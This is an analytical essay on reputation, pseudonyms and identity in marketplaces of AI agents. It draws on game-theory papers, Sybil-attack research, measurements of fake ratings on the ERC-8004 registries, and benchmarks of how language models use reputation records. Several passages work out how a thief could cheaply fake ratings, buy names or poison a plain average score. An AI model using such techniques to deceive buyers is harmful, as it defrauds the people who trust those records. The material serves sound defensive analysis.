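*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how free renaming affects a community of strangers. In each round, random pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done.

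If names are permanent, players can welcome newcomers and refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who has just cheated. But if players can easily change names, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape that penalty. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single mistake, such as a mistyped key, would end cooperation for good. The arrangement that survives requires newcomers to cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them.

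Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so a player stays for ten rounds on average. Cheating another established player gains 1 point. To cancel that gain, established players have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. A newcomer's first round is then worth −0.05 points on average instead of 1. Players recover some of this later by cheating newcomers themselves, but a player's expected total still falls from 10 points to about 9.5. If players stay for only five rounds on average, the loss is 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better.

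Dues in the prepayment example could mean shipping first at no profit. Suppose a new supplier has to deliver its first four orders before being paid, charging only its cost of $80 each, and after that earns $20 on each prepaid order. If it then steals one $100 payment and starts again under a new name, it makes $100 over five orders, the same as an established honest supplier. With only three unprofitable orders, it would make $100 over four orders while the honest supplier made $80, so stealing would pay. Deterring a supplier that can rob ten buyers before the news spreads would take about forty unprofitable orders, and few honest newcomers could afford that.

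An entry fee for each name does the same job faster. A $100 fee makes it pointless to register a name just to steal one payment, and unlike with a bond, nobody has to judge who broke a promise. But an honest supplier needs five orders to earn the fee back, so one that expects three will stay away. Friedman and Resnick add that people value money differently, so a fee that keeps out poorer honest players may still be too low to deter richer players from cheating.

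### Names for sale

People will pay for a good name because it spares them the disadvantages of starting as a newcomer. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. Owners always trade names in this market, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. In a later version of the model, Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

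The running example suggests that a thief might bid the most for a name. An honest newcomer would pay up to $80 for a name that lets it skip four unprofitable orders. A thief that could use the name to collect 50 prepayments of $100 before the first complaint would pay up to $5,000.

Selling names could still do some good. A supplier that is about to close has no future orders to protect, but if it can sell its name, it has a reason to keep shipping until the sale. However, Filipovich (2000) found that in several model economies, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. Letting customers see the sale doesn't necessarily help either. In the model of Hakenes and Peitz (2004), customers can see that a firm has a new owner and, in equilibrium, correctly believe that the new owner is good too, but a buyer agent shouldn't assume this when it faces thieves with $5,000 to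 spend.

An agent's identity is already easy to sell. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, and in the version now running, each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion objected that a rated agent may not perform the same way under a new owner. Because transfers are public, a buyer agent can look up the most recent one and ignore any deals made before it. A transfer isn't suspicious in itself, since some platforms register agents in bulk and pass them on to users. A seller can also hand over its account password, or the whole company, without recording a transfer.

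### One party posing as many

A supplier can also use several names at once and praise itself. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this trick its usual name and showed how hard it is to prevent. Without a trusted authority to check identities, strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something one party couldn't do alone, such as solving different puzzles at the same time. Even then, a party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. If the puzzles come one after another, it can pass as any number.

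Recommendations don't solve this. If a community accepts anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three names accepted can use them to vouch for as many others as it likes. Douceur concluded that a large open system needs some central authority, even if nobody calls it one. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates those addresses.

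*ERC-8004* has no such authority. It describes three public registries, which record agents' identities, ratings from their customers, and independent checks of their work. An earlier draft on Ethereum's site required an agent to authorise each customer before that customer could rate it, and acknowledged that fake customers could still inflate a rating. The contracts now in use let anyone rate an agent except its owner and operators, who can get around the ban by opening another account.

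In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. They flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if the first money in their accounts came from the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
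| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some of the flagged reviewers may be honest, because a legitimate platform can also fund many of its users' accounts. But other evidence suggests that most ratings don't come from customers. On each of the three blockchains, fewer than 2% of the ratings referred to a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made even one payment of the kind x402 normally uses there.

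At these prices, a thief could post 20 fake reports of successful $100 orders on Base for about five cents. If the buyer starts with its usual count of three kept promises and two broken ones and believes the reports, its estimate that the supplier will ship rises from 60% to 92%.

Ratings can also harm agents that did nothing wrong. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Using the median would stop this particular attack.

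Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task. This would help, but a thief can place fake orders with itself and lose only the marketplace's fee. If the fee were 1%, 20 fake orders of $100 would cost the thief $20, which it could recover from the first buyer it robbed. They also recommend making a score more expensive to influence as more money depends on it, which addresses the problem more directly.

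### Limiting what a false name can take

Limiting the damage from a broken promise may be easier than identifying the agent responsible. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities had been registered by October 2026. It proposes a system in which each participant limits how much it will risk on each party it knows. A payment to a stranger goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the two sides and has enough room left. Good feedback from the payer frees that room again, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

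Suppose the limits that honest participants have extended to a thief and all its false names total $20. Even if the thief creates 10,000 more names that trust one another completely, honest buyers have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at once. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents.

The thief could also pose as a buyer and complain about everyone, using up the room that honest suppliers need. To restrict this, Zhang and colleagues let a buyer gain influence over honest participants' limits only by first paying honest suppliers and rating them well.

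New suppliers still start at a disadvantage under this system. A supplier gets its first connection by paying a fee to one of the participants that the system trusts from the start, and it can't receive a $100 prepayment until others have extended it $100 of trust. Those trusted participants are also the kind of authority that Douceur thought an open system needed.

### Tying an agent to someone who can pay

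A more direct remedy is to connect each agent to a person or firm. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and compare it to a car's licence plate. Someone verifies the identity of the person or firm and links it to the agent or its actions. The name can stay hidden from strangers, as long as a court or another authorised party can get it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running copy of a system, which could include a list of past incidents. That helps because copies of one model can have different users and behave differently. But a supplier can shut down a copy with a bad history and start a clean one, so incidents also need to be recorded against the principal. The paper suggests that attaching a user's identity to the identifier may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, and a $100 order probably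 wouldn't qualify.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace an agent that never registered. It uses a canary, a recognisable marker in the exchange that lets the company hosting the model find the session and customer account in its logs. This could identify a careless supplier, or a thief that used a hosted model under its own account. It can't identify a thief that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because no outside company has the logs.

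Arbel and colleagues would go further and create "algorithmic corporations", companies run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. Each company could hold property and be sued, and its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. A buyer could then check who was making the promise before paying. The buyer should also check what the company owns, since a company with $50 in its account has little to lose by stealing $100.

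In November 2025, a key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. The *ERC-8004* data don't settle the question, because the standard gives an agent a number without requiring its owner to identify themselves.

### Privacy and open entry

Honest traders also have reasons to hide their names. For example, a buyer may not want competitors to see what it is ordering. Friedman and Resnick showed that a market can protect this privacy and still prevent renaming by giving each participant one identifier that can't be replaced.

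An intermediary can limit each participant to one name in a market without learning which name belongs to whom. In a paper version of the method, the participant writes a new name on a letter and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. The intermediary checks the participant's real identity, confirms that the participant has never had a name in this market and signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the participant can prove that the intermediary approved the name, although the intermediary never saw it. Cryptography can do the same with digital keys. The intermediary might still guess who is who by watching when new names appear, so participants should wait a while before using theirs.

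Under this system, other traders can refuse to deal with a cheat, but they can't sue it because nobody knows who it is. If an intermediary keeps the real names and reveals them when a court asks, a lawsuit becomes possible, but every trader then depends on the intermediary to keep those names safe. For a $100 order, the anonymous system is probably better, since suing over so little rarely pays.

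Penalties are harder to apply to firms because one firm may legitimately run hundreds of agents, and its owners can set up another company. The market should therefore issue one identifier per principal and treat companies with the same owner as one principal. A thief could still pay other people to lend it their identities, but the system would be useful if borrowing an identity cost more than the thief could steal with it.

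An agent with a permanent name doesn't have to be punished forever for breaking its word. In Friedman and Resnick's model with fixed names, refusing to cooperate with a cheater for one round is enough to keep players honest.

### When thousands of agents share a model

One agent's breach may also be evidence about other agents that use the same model. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a newly released model has a flaw that makes suppliers' agents fail on half of their orders, for example by forgetting to enter them. Without the flaw, they fail on 10%. The buyer therefore estimates an 86% chance that any one of them will deliver, so it prepays. Then one of these agents fails to deliver. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw rises to 36%, and the estimate for every other supplier using the model drops to 76%, just below the 77% threshold. A single failure would stop the buyer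 from prepaying thousands of suppliers that had done nothing wrong.

If the buyer learns that the supplier had ordered its agent to keep the money, the failure is much weaker evidence about the model, and the estimate for the others should stay close to 86%. A buyer therefore needs to find out why a promise failed before deciding whom to distrust.

Shared blame can be useful because it reaches the developer. If buyers avoid a faulty model, suppliers will stop paying its developer, who is best able to fix it. But shared blame does little to deter any one supplier from stealing. If 1,000 suppliers share a model's reputation, each bears only a small part of the damage its own theft does.

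### What models do with accurate records

Better identifiers would achieve little if agents made poor use of the records attached to them. There is some reason to worry that agents do, based on the benchmark Tewolde and colleagues used to test binding contracts, which covers more than 50,000 decisions. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. In two others, players changed partners every round. One showed players their partner's recent moves, and the other also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

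Changing partners cut the models' share of the possible gain from 59% to 32% with the simpler record and to 23% with the fuller one, though the error ranges of the last two figures overlap. Every record was accurate and no model could take a new name, so false identities can't explain the drop. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that selfish players could rationally cooperate under all these arrangements, and the 80% chance of another round was comfortably high enough for that.

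The models punished partners with bad records but didn't reward those with good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Yet they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. A model that punishes a cheat also adds a defection to its own record, and later partners may punish it for that. The fuller record didn't raise cooperation, even though it should have helped later partners tell punishment from cheating.

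Also contrary to the theory, models with changing partners tended to cooperate less when they were shown more past rounds or when future rounds were more likely. The researchers suspect that the models handled long histories badly. One version of Gemini 3 Flash did best of all with binding contracts but worst with both kinds of record.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, the result for repeated play rose from 59% to 99%, but they couldn't run that simulation for play with changing partners. Until someone shows an improvement, a firm should give its buyer agent a fixed rule for turning records into a probability instead of relying on the model's interpretation.

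### What would settle the question

Nobody seems to have measured whether breaking a promise lowers an agent's later earnings in a market where it can change its name. Xiong and colleagues left the financial effects of fake ratings to future work. Their payment data suggest that many agents have little income to lose, since among the agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received only 70 cents.

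To measure the penalty, a study would have to follow the principal across all its names. Suppose a supplier makes $200 a week, steals one payment and never gets another order under that name. A researcher who tracked only that name would see its income fall to zero. But if the supplier makes $40 in its first week under a new name and $200 a week after that, it loses only $160. That is enough to deter it from stealing one payment, which gains it $80, but not from stealing three on the same day.

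Comparing cheats with honest suppliers could mislead, because a firm that is already failing may be more likely to cheat. Researchers could instead run their own suppliers in a real market, much as the eBay experimenters sold postcards under several names. The researchers would choose at random which suppliers broke a promise, and compensate the buyers afterwards. A new name would be free in some trials, cost $20 or $100 in others, and be forbidden in the rest.

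If a breach lowered an agent's earnings only where new names were expensive or forbidden, the weak point would be agents' ability to change names, and tying them to their principals would be worth the loss of privacy. If a breach barely affected earnings even where no agent could change its name, buyers would be ignoring the records they already had, and better identifiers alone wouldn't protect them.
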